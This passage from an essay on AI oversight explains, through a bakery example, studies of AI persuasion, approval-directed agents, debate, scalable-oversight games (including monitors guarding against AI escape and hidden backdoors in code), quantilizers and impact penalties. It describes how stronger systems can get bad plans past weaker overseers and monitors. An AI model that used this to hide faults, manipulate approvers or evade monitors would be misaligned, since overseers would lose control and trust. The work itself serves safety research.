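The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. Normally the AI answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to a similar pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

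The baker could therefore weaken a persuasive system by requiring short reports. But it would still be about as persuasive as a world-class debater, and the limit would also reduce honest disclosure, because 50 words are hardly enough to list the savings, the new shifts and the temperature of the cold room.

The models in these experiments were told to persuade, so the results show what current models can do, not what they do when asked to lower an electricity bill. A 13-point shift is also far from control over a person, and people may be more careful with their own business than with a stranger's policy question. Still, the baker deals with her system mainly through text, and she has no one to argue the other side.

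A system like the persuasive adviser that knew no chemistry also looks feasible. Developers can train very small models to persuade as well as the largest commercial ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), which summarizes earlier work with nearly 77,000 participants.

### Approval for each step

Christiano's idea of an approval-directed agent takes the opposite approach to a ban on modelling people. At each step, the agent does what its overseer would rate most highly, rather than what would lead to the best results by its own measure. The overseer's judgment replaces U, so the agent has no goal in the world that would be easier to reach if she were out of the way.

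In the discussion under *Task-directed AGI* on Arbital, Christiano argued that mistakes by such systems would mostly be mild. He feared failures in which a machine skilfully pursues an alien goal, and a slightly wrong guess about what the overseer wants doesn't cause that kind of failure. A system can predict that the overseer would object to dying without a subtle grasp of human values. He thought a program could learn to recognise most instructions that a person might vigorously object to, but he added the condition that nobody optimize plans to get past that program, which he said "should never ever happen".

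Yudkowsky doubted that any approval-directed design could meet this condition. He expected such a system to search for proposals that the overseer would approve, and so to find one that she approves by mistake and that kills her. The system would have correctly predicted her approval. He expected Christiano to then add a correction, after which he would find another flaw, and so on. Yudkowsky said that Christiano would have solved the whole problem in principle if he could write down a useful design that killed people only when it made a factual error, but that Christiano hadn't yet done so.

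They agree more than the tone suggests, since both think it is dangerous to search for plans that get past the overseer's judgment. The danger depends largely on how the system comes up with candidate plans. If it only imitates what the overseer would do, it has little opportunity to exploit her mistakes, but it also won't plan much better than she does. If it searches a thousand options for the one she would rate highest, it is again selecting for what looks good to her, and may find a plan that exploits her mistakes. Christiano conceded that choosing by approval instead of imitation might bring additional problems, depending on the details.

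MONA, a method from Google DeepMind (2025), applies a related idea to training. It rewards each step for how good an overseer expects it to be, not for what happens later. Suppose that in January the bakery system starts putting good news at the top of its reports, and by March the owner is approving more plans. Training on results would strengthen the habit because of those approvals, even if nobody had noticed a connection. MONA would reward the habit only if the overseer looked at the January report and thought this was a good way to write it, so the system would get no extra reward for the approvals in March.

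This is close to what Amodei asked for in 2013, because the overseer's later reaction no longer shapes what the system learns to do. But she can still overrate a single step, so the system can still be rewarded for a step that misleads her before she rates it.

The method also limits performance. Suppose the system tries an odd-looking oven schedule that saves a lot of money for reasons nobody foresaw. Training on results would reward this immediately. With MONA, the system gets no reward for it until the overseer has looked at the bills, worked out why the schedule helps and started to rate such steps highly. The system can still be faster and more thorough than she is, but it can't learn from results alone that a step she thinks pointless is a good one. As the capability gap widens, more of the system's best strategies are likely to begin with such a step.

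## How oversight fares as the capability gap grows

Experiments with one system of fixed ability show how many errors people miss, but not how quickly that number rises as the system improves. Engels and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They studied scalable oversight, methods that let weaker overseers, human or machine, supervise stronger systems. They had up to fourteen language models play four games as guard and opponent, and used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 Elo points ahead of the guard in general ability.

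### Four games

In Mafia, five villagers (the guards) discuss and vote to identify the sixth player, who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge (the guard) picks the more convincing answer. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a program, and the guard inspects the program. In Wargames, set in a fictional AI company, a monitor (the guard) tries to keep the company's AI from escaping while a third model narrates and decides what happens.

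Engels and colleagues' curve for skill has one plateau for very weak players and another for perfect ones. They tested it on a simple counting game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose. The results roughly followed the curve, and once models had found the winning strategy, further increases in general ability didn't improve their play.

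The upper plateau is the best case for a user who approves plans. If the bakery owner can check a shift rota for clashes perfectly, she will catch every clash, even if the system is a thousand points above her. But Engels and colleagues assumed no such ceiling when they made their estimates for the four oversight games:

| Game | Effect of more general ability | Chance that oversight holds at a gap of 400 points |
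|---|---|---|
| Debate | Helps the judge, hardly affects the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Helps both sides, but the guards more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps the opponent much more than the guard | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps the guard, hardly affects the opponent | 9.4% |

Chatbot Arena is again the measure of general ability, and a lead of 400 points there means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. Oversight fails about nine times in ten in three of the games, where a player who acts at random almost never wins. It succeeds much more often in the fourth game, Debate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time, and oversight does barely better than that.

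The capability gap only partly explains these low figures. In Wargames, stronger opponents did hardly any better than weak ones, so a weak guard would probably lose most of its games even with no gap. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often, but only because they more often produced a working program that contained a fault. Guards found the faults in these programs about as often as they found those in weaker opponents' programs. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of approval, though the result might differ for faults that span many files.

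### Many small steps or one large one

The rates in the table already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, people trust the stronger system too, and it checks the next one. The baker may be unable to judge a plan from this year's system, but she may know last year's system well enough to trust it, and that system may be able to judge the plan. If a single check misses a problem, the later checks can't be relied on, because a system that nobody should have trusted carries out the next one.

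In the simplest case that Engels and colleagues analyse, each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. Let G be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and b the guard's lead in the game over an opponent of the same general ability. Then their formula becomes

chance that the whole chain holds = (1 + 10^((G/n − b)/400))^(−n)

For a total gap of 800 points, it gives these results:

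| Guard's lead over an equal (b) | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | Almost 0 |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 9% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 78% |

When the lead is 800 points, a guard that faces all of it at once has an even chance of winning. If two guards face 400 points each, each wins ten times in eleven, and the chance that both win is 83 per cent. Smaller steps help because the odds against a guard fall by a factor of ten for every 400 points taken off the gap it faces.

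With twenty steps, each guard faces an opponent only 40 points above it, but it still loses about one game in 80. Smaller steps would hardly lower that rate, because even an equal opponent sometimes wins. Every extra step also adds another chance to lose, so beyond a certain number of steps the added risk outweighs the benefit. If the guard has no lead, it loses half its games against an equal, and each added step makes the chain less reliable.

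Engels and colleagues show that as the gap G becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points. At a gap of 1,500 points, the best number would be nine. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where general ability helps guards more than opponents, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one for wider gaps.

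### Reasons to distrust the exact figures

The models in the study had Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues estimated the rates for a 400-point gap by extending fitted lines and multiplying the results of single steps. They never ran a whole chain, in which the outcome of one step could affect the next. A chain would do better than the multiplication suggests if the same rare situations defeated every guard, because its failures would coincide. It would do worse if a guard became slightly worse at its job after missing a small fault.

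The calculation also assumes that a system can be trusted once a guard has beaten it. But finding a hidden fault shows only that the system hides faults, which is a good reason not to promote it. In practice, developers would have to use what the guard finds to retrain the stronger system, and the games don't test whether that works.

The study dates from early 2025, and its strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. Models have since become much better at both sides of these games, perhaps at different rates. The researchers also instructed the opponents to win, so the rate for Backdoor Code doesn't mean a user would approve nine in ten of an ordinary system's bad plans.

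The overseers in these games were also language models, whereas the user who approves a plan is a person. People have no Arena rating. A user may be far better than any 2025 model at noticing that a plan would ruin her business, but far worse at reading a thousand lines of code.

### People with an AI assistant

Three years earlier, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had tested people for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used a design called sandwiching, which they adapted from a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The researchers choose a task where an AI model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Ordinary people then use the model to do the task without expert help, and the researchers check their answers against the experts' answers.

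In the experiment, participants answered multiple-choice questions from difficult exams, and questions about 5,000-word stories they had five minutes to read. They could chat with an assistant that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

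Participants working with the model did better than either did alone. To see whether the model contradicted itself, they asked it about each possible answer in a separate conversation. For the stories, they asked it for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. The baker could use both methods to check a plan.

But participants' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, and participants went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Bowman and colleagues also note that they told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody can do for a plan that goes beyond expert knowledge, and that they left out two of the ten participants, who had beaten the model without its help.

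### Debates and critics

A single assistant can give a user a one-sided account. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, the judge only needs to be able to tell which system has the better argument, and a more capable liar also faces a more capable critic.

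*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people in five experiments. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 served as the debaters. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Among people who read a debate, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one side, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

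Debate helped people where a lone adviser did not, even though the debaters probably knew far more than the judges. But the judges were right only 57.6 per cent of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several judges and gave confident judges more weight, the groups were right 65.3 per cent of the time. After a debate, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right three times in four, but only 28 per cent of judgments were that confident. A user who approved a plan only when a debate left her that sure would make fewer mistakes, but she would turn down most plans.

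Among AI judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal offer an explanation for mixed results like these in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They had a strong model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. In some runs the judge received only the solver's defence, and in others it also received a critic's argument. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two.

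The size of the gap in solving ability did not explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the logic puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5 per cent, yet the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points. In a pair of gpt-oss models with solving rates of 68 and 59 per cent, the critic had almost no effect. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked what it said. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution less often when it had a critic. In the sample of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had done so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that if a second system warns the baker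 about bacteria at 12 degrees, she should look up how fast they grow instead of deciding which system sounds more sensible.

One round of criticism provided nearly all the benefit in that study, and further rebuttals added nothing. An additional round did help in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google DeepMind team trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker model acting as judge. Without a critic, the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, although the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic trained alongside the model, the share peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent.

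Then the team widened the gap by switching off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but when the solver could also reply to the critic, the trained model was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. More debate can therefore make up for some loss of ability in the judge. The method needed careful adjustment, because a critic with no word limit soon won almost every time, even when the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their judge and their trained model were built alike, and that people overseeing a superhuman system may fail in quite different ways.

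A very weak judge may do better with advisers who cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. In its results for one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average with cooperation than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The best way to help a user may therefore change as the gap widens, but cooperation also depends more than debate on the advisers being right when they agree.

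There are mathematical results on debate too, but they cover only some problems. A dishonest debater might present an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate procedure with guarantees even in the worst case, provided the problem is "sufficiently stable", meaning roughly that small errors in the intermediate steps don't change the answer much. Calculating a bakery's electricity bill is probably stable in this sense, but assessing a plan that is safe at 5 degrees and deadly at 12 may not be.

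### The user and her AI helpers

In a discussion with Yudkowsky on Arbital, Christiano argued that a user's AI helpers should be counted on the user's side. He wrote that relying on human ability to choose good short-term plans should mean relying on the ability of "humans working in concert with other genies". He called this a key fact and thought it shouldn't be controversial. If he is right, comparing a new system with an unaided person is misleading. The person's helpers improve along with the systems they check, so the gap between the newest system and a person with helpers could stay narrow even as the gap between that system and the person alone grows without limit.

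Critics reply that nobody can train a checking system on real examples of catastrophic plans, so it may fail on the first one it checks. Christiano responded by asking why the planner should be able to handle plans unlike any in its training if the checker can't. Elasky and colleagues' results partly support him. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at producing them, solving 60 to 74 per cent of the problems but judging 76 to 91 per cent of solutions correctly. In two of the pairs, this was still not enough to help the judge.

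Helpers also need supervision, and the effort can grow exponentially, as Christiano warned. Suppose the baker needs reports from three AI helpers before she can approve a plan, and she can't rely on any report until three more helpers have reported on it. The fifth layer would contain 243 reports. In practice she would have to trust some helpers without checking them.

The more serious objection is that the helpers may share the planner's faults. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three helpers misses one disastrous plan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same plan only once in a thousand. But if half of each helper's misses come from the same gap in their training data, about one disastrous plan in twenty gets past all three, and adding a hundred more helpers with the same training would not change that. The specialists who checked AI-written research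 reports had this problem whenever they and their AI agent were both wrong.

Carro and colleagues examined shared errors by forming panels of AI judges and giving some of them a false belief. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer. In panels of three, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7 per cent of the time. Larger panels of copies did not do significantly better.

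Panels that mixed models from three companies did better. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, and outnumbered judges were more likely to change their minds if they were wrong than if they were right. The judges in mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not explain all of the benefit. The experiment tested how panels handle a shared error, but because the researchers planted the false beliefs, it didn't measure how often real systems share one.

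The results suggest that the baker should get her second opinion from a different company's model. The two models' errors may still not be independent, because companies train on much of the same text. She could also add a check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as a thermometer or a phone call to a food inspector. Joining a discussion with AI systems may not be enough. When people in the same study discussed a debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, their accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

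### How wide a gap is tolerable

In the simple case above, with one step and one point of skill for each point of general ability, the formula can be turned round to give the widest tolerable gap. If r is the share of contests that the guard must win, then

widest tolerable gap = b − 400 × log10(r/(1 − r))

Suppose the guard leads an equally able opponent by 800 points. If the guard needs to win only nine contests in ten, the opponent can be 418 points ahead in general ability. If the guard has to win 99 in 100, the tolerable gap shrinks to about 2 points. To win 999 in 1,000, the guard would have to be about 400 points more able than the system it oversees. The tolerable gap therefore depends as much on the error rate the user can accept as on the system, and a user who approves plans that could kill people can accept very few errors.

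It depends equally on b, which nobody has measured for a person reading a plan. Her lead would be enormous if she only had to multiply two factors, and might be negative if she had to judge a ten-year strategy. A critic, a debate or a year of experience would also change it. A single threshold for all tasks would require b to be about the same for every task, but it varied widely across four simple games.

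Based on these figures, an overseer's approval is probably poor protection against a system that is trying to get a bad plan accepted and is 400 Elo points more capable than the overseer, at least on tasks like these games, even with a chain of intermediate checkers. Someone who relies on approval at that gap needs evidence that the system isn't trying to get bad plans accepted, or a test that gets no harder to apply as the system improves. If the system isn't trying to get bad plans accepted, the Elo gap is a poor measure of the danger, which depends more on how often its plans contain hidden harms and whether anyone on the user's side knows enough to look for them.

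## Limits on the system's capability

However carefully the bakery owner reads, she will sometimes approve a bad plan from a system that plans far better than she does. P3 is the premise that limits contain the harm from a mistaken approval. The mechanical stop in the cold room does this only because an engineer anticipated spoiled food, and a harm that nobody has anticipated is harder to contain.

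People have proposed at least six kinds of limit. Limits on the system's domain, resources, reach and self-modification restrict what a plan can do after the user approves it. Limits on side effects and on how strongly the system optimizes change which plans it proposes, so the user receives fewer harmful ones.

### Domain, resources, reach and self-modification

A domain limit restricts the system to one kind of work. If the bakery's system is allowed to manage only electricity, it can't rewrite recipes or negotiate with the landlord. But the cold room runs on electricity, so a plan that stays within that domain can still spoil the custard.

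Making a general system incompetent outside its domain is also difficult. Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* that such a system would not have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its makers couldn't set the two at different levels of ability. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest building an AI whose knowledge covers only one field. That would limit what it can plan, but a system with knowledge only of electricity couldn't warn the owner that custard spoils. The paper also suggests a short planning horizon, which makes elaborate schemes harder but, as Yudkowsky objected in 2013, leaves slow harms out of the forecast.

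A resource limit caps the system's money, computing power or time. With a budget of £500, the system can't buy a new compressor or hire a contractor. Such a limit works well against plans that are dangerous because they are big. However, the cost of a plan is a poor guide to the harm it does. Warming the cold room saves money, and £500 is enough for the deposit on a lease that commits the owner to £40,000.

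A limit on reach restricts which machines, accounts and people the system can contact. Permissions set outside the model can enforce this limit. A system without email can't sign a contract with the supplier, but it can still recommend that the owner sign one, and she may do so.

A ban on self-modification stops the system from changing its own code. In the 2013 discussion that MIRI published, Yudkowsky called every such change a potentially critical failure, because an error could permanently alter what the system is trying to do. But the ban doesn't stop the system from including a new program in a plan, and the owner might approve the program and install it as a forecasting add-on. Yudkowsky noted that people could ask a planner like Karnofsky's to design parts of itself.

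All four limits have the same weakness. More money, access or computing power would help with nearly any goal, so a strong search tends to find plans that obtain them in ways the wording of the limits doesn't cover. Yudkowsky compared the designer's task to whack-a-mole, because a designer can always imagine a way to block a particular loophole, but there are too many loopholes to block one by one. Muehlhauser added that a superintelligence could predict which constraints people would think of and plan around them.

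Steinhardt preferred to start with a list of actions the system may take. This is safer than a list of prohibitions because it rules out any action nobody considered. But permitted actions can still have effects nobody considered. For example, the owner would certainly have allowed the system to set the cold room's temperature.

Yudkowsky argues that limits should keep the system from ever running a dangerous search, so that safety doesn't depend on the search returning a harmless answer. Weaker forms of optimization and penalties for side effects are attempts to get closer to this.

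### A penalty for side effects

Nobody can list every harm in advance. But a system that avoided large effects of every kind would avoid the large harmful ones too. Attainable Utility Preservation, a method that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020, tries to achieve this by measuring how much a plan changes what the system could do afterwards. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out the formula. Let R(a) be the score of plan a on the user's request, and let a₀ be the plan of doing nothing. The designer picks several auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(a) is how well the system could pursue goal i after carrying out plan a. The system then maximizes

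R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(a₀)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody has to want the auxiliary goals, because they serve only as gauges. If a plan gave the system control of the local power grid, it could suddenly pursue almost any goal better, and most of the gauges would jump. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it discourages the system from collecting power that might be useful later.

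The gauges can miss a narrow harm, however. Suppose the designer uses three, for running the ovens, lighting the shop and filling the rota, and each reads 10 if the system does nothing. Warming the cold room would save 24 per cent and lower one gauge to 9.7, a change of 0.3 out of a total of 30, or 0.01. If λ is 100, the penalty is 1 point and the plan scores 23. Replacing the old ovens would save 20 per cent but raise the oven gauge to 13, a change of 0.1, so the penalty is 10 points and the plan scores 10. Warming the cold room therefore scores higher, even though it spoils the custard.

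A fourth gauge for food safety would correct the ranking, but only if someone thought of food safety in advance. The penalty is therefore more useful against disasters in which a system gains broad power than against a quiet poisoning. It also applies to one bakery at a time, so ten thousand small effects could each pass it.

### Quantilizers

Another way to avoid extreme plans is to search less hard for the best plan. The simplest version is a satisficer, which takes the first plan that scores above a threshold, such as a 20 per cent saving in electricity. The usual objection is that a satisficer could pass the threshold by starting a second program that saves as much electricity as possible.

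Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called a quantilizer in a 2016 paper. It needs a trusted set of plans with a probability for each, such as those an experienced bakery manager might propose. The quantilizer ranks these plans by score, keeps the best fraction q (the best tenth if q is 0.1), and picks one of those at random. A manager would hardly ever propose building a program that saves electricity regardless of the consequences, so a quantilizer would hardly ever pick that plan.

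The method comes with a limit on harm that takes only two steps to derive. Let T(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted set, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The plans it keeps have a total probability of q in the trusted set. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each of them by q, and every other plan gets 0. (If a plan lies exactly on the boundary, the quantilizer keeps part of its probability.) So for every plan

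Q(a) ≤ T(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm of the quantilizer = ΣQ(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × ΣT(a)c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of a plan drawn from the trusted set. Suppose one in a million of the manager's plans causes a disaster, and a disaster counts as a harm of 1, so the sum is 0.000001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001, or one disaster in 10,000 plans. It is that high only if every disastrous plan is in the best-scoring 1%. If disasters are unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in a million.

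The derivation doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the bound covers harms that nobody has listed. It also holds however clever the ranking is, so even a system a thousand times better than the owner at predicting savings can't exceed it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense.

In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,000 plans were harmful, and the owner would miss the danger in four of them. With all 40 at the top of the ranking, she was certain to approve one of those four. Suppose instead that all 1,000 plans are equally likely in the trusted set, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the best 100. If the owner refuses the 36 dangerous plans she recognises and the system draws again after each refusal, she will accept one of 64 plans, of which four are harmful. The chance of harm is then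 one in 16, which is still much worse than the one in 241 she would get with no ranking at all. But her review now reduces the risk, which would be 40% if she accepted the first plan drawn.

### Outdoing the trusted set

The bound weakens as users demand better plans. If the owner wants a plan that the manager would match only once in a hundred tries, q has to be about 0.01, and the harm can be up to 100 times greater. If she wants one that the manager would match once in a million tries, the factor is a million, so an average harm of 0.000001 allows an expected harm of 1, and the bound permits certain disaster. When the system picks only from the top of the ranking, it is more likely to choose the rare plans there, which may include disastrous ones as well as brilliant ones.

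No value of q lets the system choose a plan that the manager would never propose, because such plans have zero probability. For example, the system could not choose to adjust the cold room every few minutes from forty sensor readings unless the trusted set included that plan.

MIRI also mentions a problem with repeated use. If each decision does separate harm, ten decisions with q = 0.1 still do at most ten times the trusted amount of harm. But harm can also come from a combination of decisions, such as a week of cold room settings that are each unremarkable. Any particular sequence of ten choices can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely under the quantilizer as under the manager, which makes the guarantee useless.

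The bound also depends on the quality of the trusted set. Carey (2019) found in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that a quantilizer has no guaranteed level of performance if plans have effects the score doesn't measure and there is no upper limit to the good those effects can do. For example, the manager's plans might be fine on average because some help the staff greatly while others harm them badly. A quantilizer that ranks plans by savings might keep the harmful ones and drop the helpful ones.

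Carey also tried the method on three computer games, giving the system a slightly wrong score to pursue in each. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward without falling. In all three games, systems that simply maximized the wrong score did badly at the real aim, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of human play, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better in the robot game, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was video pinball, the only game in which the method had a theoretical guarantee.

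Developers of language models have used a cruder relative of this method for years. When they train a model on human approval, they often add a penalty for straying too far from the base model, which only predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty will become unreliable in more advanced systems. A model that has learned from limited data how a trusted person acts must allow some chance that the person would act strangely in an unfamiliar situation, and a strong optimizer can exploit that. They say present systems are too weak to show the exact failure their theory predicts, but they found some evidence for it when they trained a language model.

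Some developers have dropped the penalty for moving a model away from its starting point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large training projects that did without it. In one, the developers argued that a model need not stay close to its starting point if moving away improves its reasoning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that quantilizers and satisficers would probably not add enough safety to justify the lost capability, because they weaken all of a system's planning, including the harmless part.

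### Tightening the limit after each failure

A designer who wants to weaken only the dangerous part needs some way of telling when to be strict. Overman and Bayati developed a method for this, which they call Calibrated Collective Oversight. It replaces the gauges in Turner's formula with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. The overseers don't have to know which plan is best. They only have to score a risky plan differently from a cautious default, a₀. If U(a) is the main system's own score for plan a, and qᵢ(a) is the score from overseer i, the method chooses the plan with the highest value of

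U(a) − λ × Σ|qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

After each plan, it changes λ according to the rule

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the plan did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the share of all plans that the user will tolerate being harmful, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful plan raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless plans undo the effect of one harmful plan, so the system settles at about one harmful plan in 20.

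The guarantee follows from this rule. Let L be the value of λ above which the penalty outweighs any possible gain, so that the system always falls back on the default. The default is harmless by assumption, so λ can rise past L by at most one adjustment and then has to fall. That restricts how often harm can push it up. If λ starts at λ₀, then after n plans

share of harmful plans ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

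If (L − λ₀)/η is 9, for example, the extra term is 0.1 after 100 plans and 0.001 after 10,000. The result holds even if an adversary picks the situations the system faces. It requires a harmless default, overseers who give each of the other plans a different total score, and someone who can tell after each plan whether it did harm.

The capability gap affects the guarantee through L. Overman and Bayati show that some value of λ no greater than B/κ is safe, where B is the most that any plan could gain over the default and κ is the smallest difference that the overseers register for a harmful plan. If a smarter system's harmful plans look half as unusual to the overseers, B/κ doubles, and more plans may do harm before the limit becomes strict enough.

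In the main experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems, using a different amount of effort for each solution. In about half the cases, the researchers told the agent to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution, and each copy saw only four other files from the project. The least thorough solution served as the default.

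| Rule for choosing a solution | Solutions with a hidden fault | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately harmful agent close to the chosen rate, but the agent lost most of its advantage in solving problems. Its lead over the default fell from 17 percentage points without limits to 2.3 points with a target of 5 per cent.

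The limit reduced the reward less in a text adventure game where players can gain points by lying, stealing or hurting others. With no limit, the agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent without reducing the reward, which was 55.5, apparently because decent behaviour often led to good scores. With a target of 5 per cent, the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by an agent that always took the safest action.

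Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. It learns from harm only after it happens, so it protects the baker against a series of sour batches but not against a first plan that kills a customer. The researchers also knew which solutions in the experiment contained a fault, because they had ordered it, whereas the baker may never find out which of the plans she approved did harm.

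### A planner with little memory

At the 2013 meeting, Amodei proposed another kind of limit, that the system store as little as possible between requests. His starting example was Google Maps. If you ask it for a route to Palo Alto, drive a mile and ask again, it can easily work out the route from scratch, so you could shut it down in between without losing much. He thought a planner like that would have less scope to manipulate people, though he didn't claim it would be unable to.

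Yudkowsky's objection that the system would manipulate its users again after a restart depends on long plans having to be coherent. If the system can design the rest of an aeroplane around a finished wing without its old notes, it can also work out again whatever it was trying to do to its users. If it can't, erasing its memory hinders the manipulation but also stops it from finishing the aeroplane. Steinhardt also objected, on practical grounds, that anything that learns about the world has to store a good deal of information.

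This argument is convincing for manipulation that follows from the task itself, but less so for manipulation that depends on experience with a particular person. Suppose the system has learned over several months that the owner approves more plans when the report mentions her grandmother. If it loses that information, it can use only what works on people in general. The drawback is that it also loses useful facts, so she has to tell it every time that nobody starts before four.

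### Systems without goals

Participants at the meeting also discussed whether one could build an oracle with no goals at all. Yudkowsky said "maybe", but he thought it would take 50 years more work than Friendly AI, the Institute's name for an AI whose goals are good for people. He already considered Friendly AI extremely difficult to build. When Steinhardt summarized his view of the oracle as "safe but too slow", Yudkowsky corrected it to "safe but hard to make".

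He gave a reason for the 50 years but no calculation. He expected people to build advanced AI with a lot of help from AI, and he couldn't see how a system without goals could pursue a better design, so he thought human programmers would have to understand and write all of it themselves. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that programmers already got help from software without goals, such as compilers and proof assistants. Amodei suggested that many such tools, each tested separately, might together make up for the lack of a self-improving agent.

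In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea into the fullest case for doing without a general agent. He argued that people can get everything they want from superintelligent AI through a large collection of services. A service, such as a translation program, performs a bounded task with bounded resources and time, and does not plan for anything beyond that task. AI research is also a set of tasks, such as proposing a design, running a test or comparing results. Services could therefore speed up the development of new services without any single system needing to direct its own improvement.

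In the bakery, one service would forecast electricity prices, another would draw up rotas, and a third would assess food safety. Each could be far better than any person at its job. The food safety service would not be rewarded for a lower electricity bill, so it would have no reason to overlook the custard. The owner could also buy services from competing suppliers and compare their answers, and she would still choose the goals.

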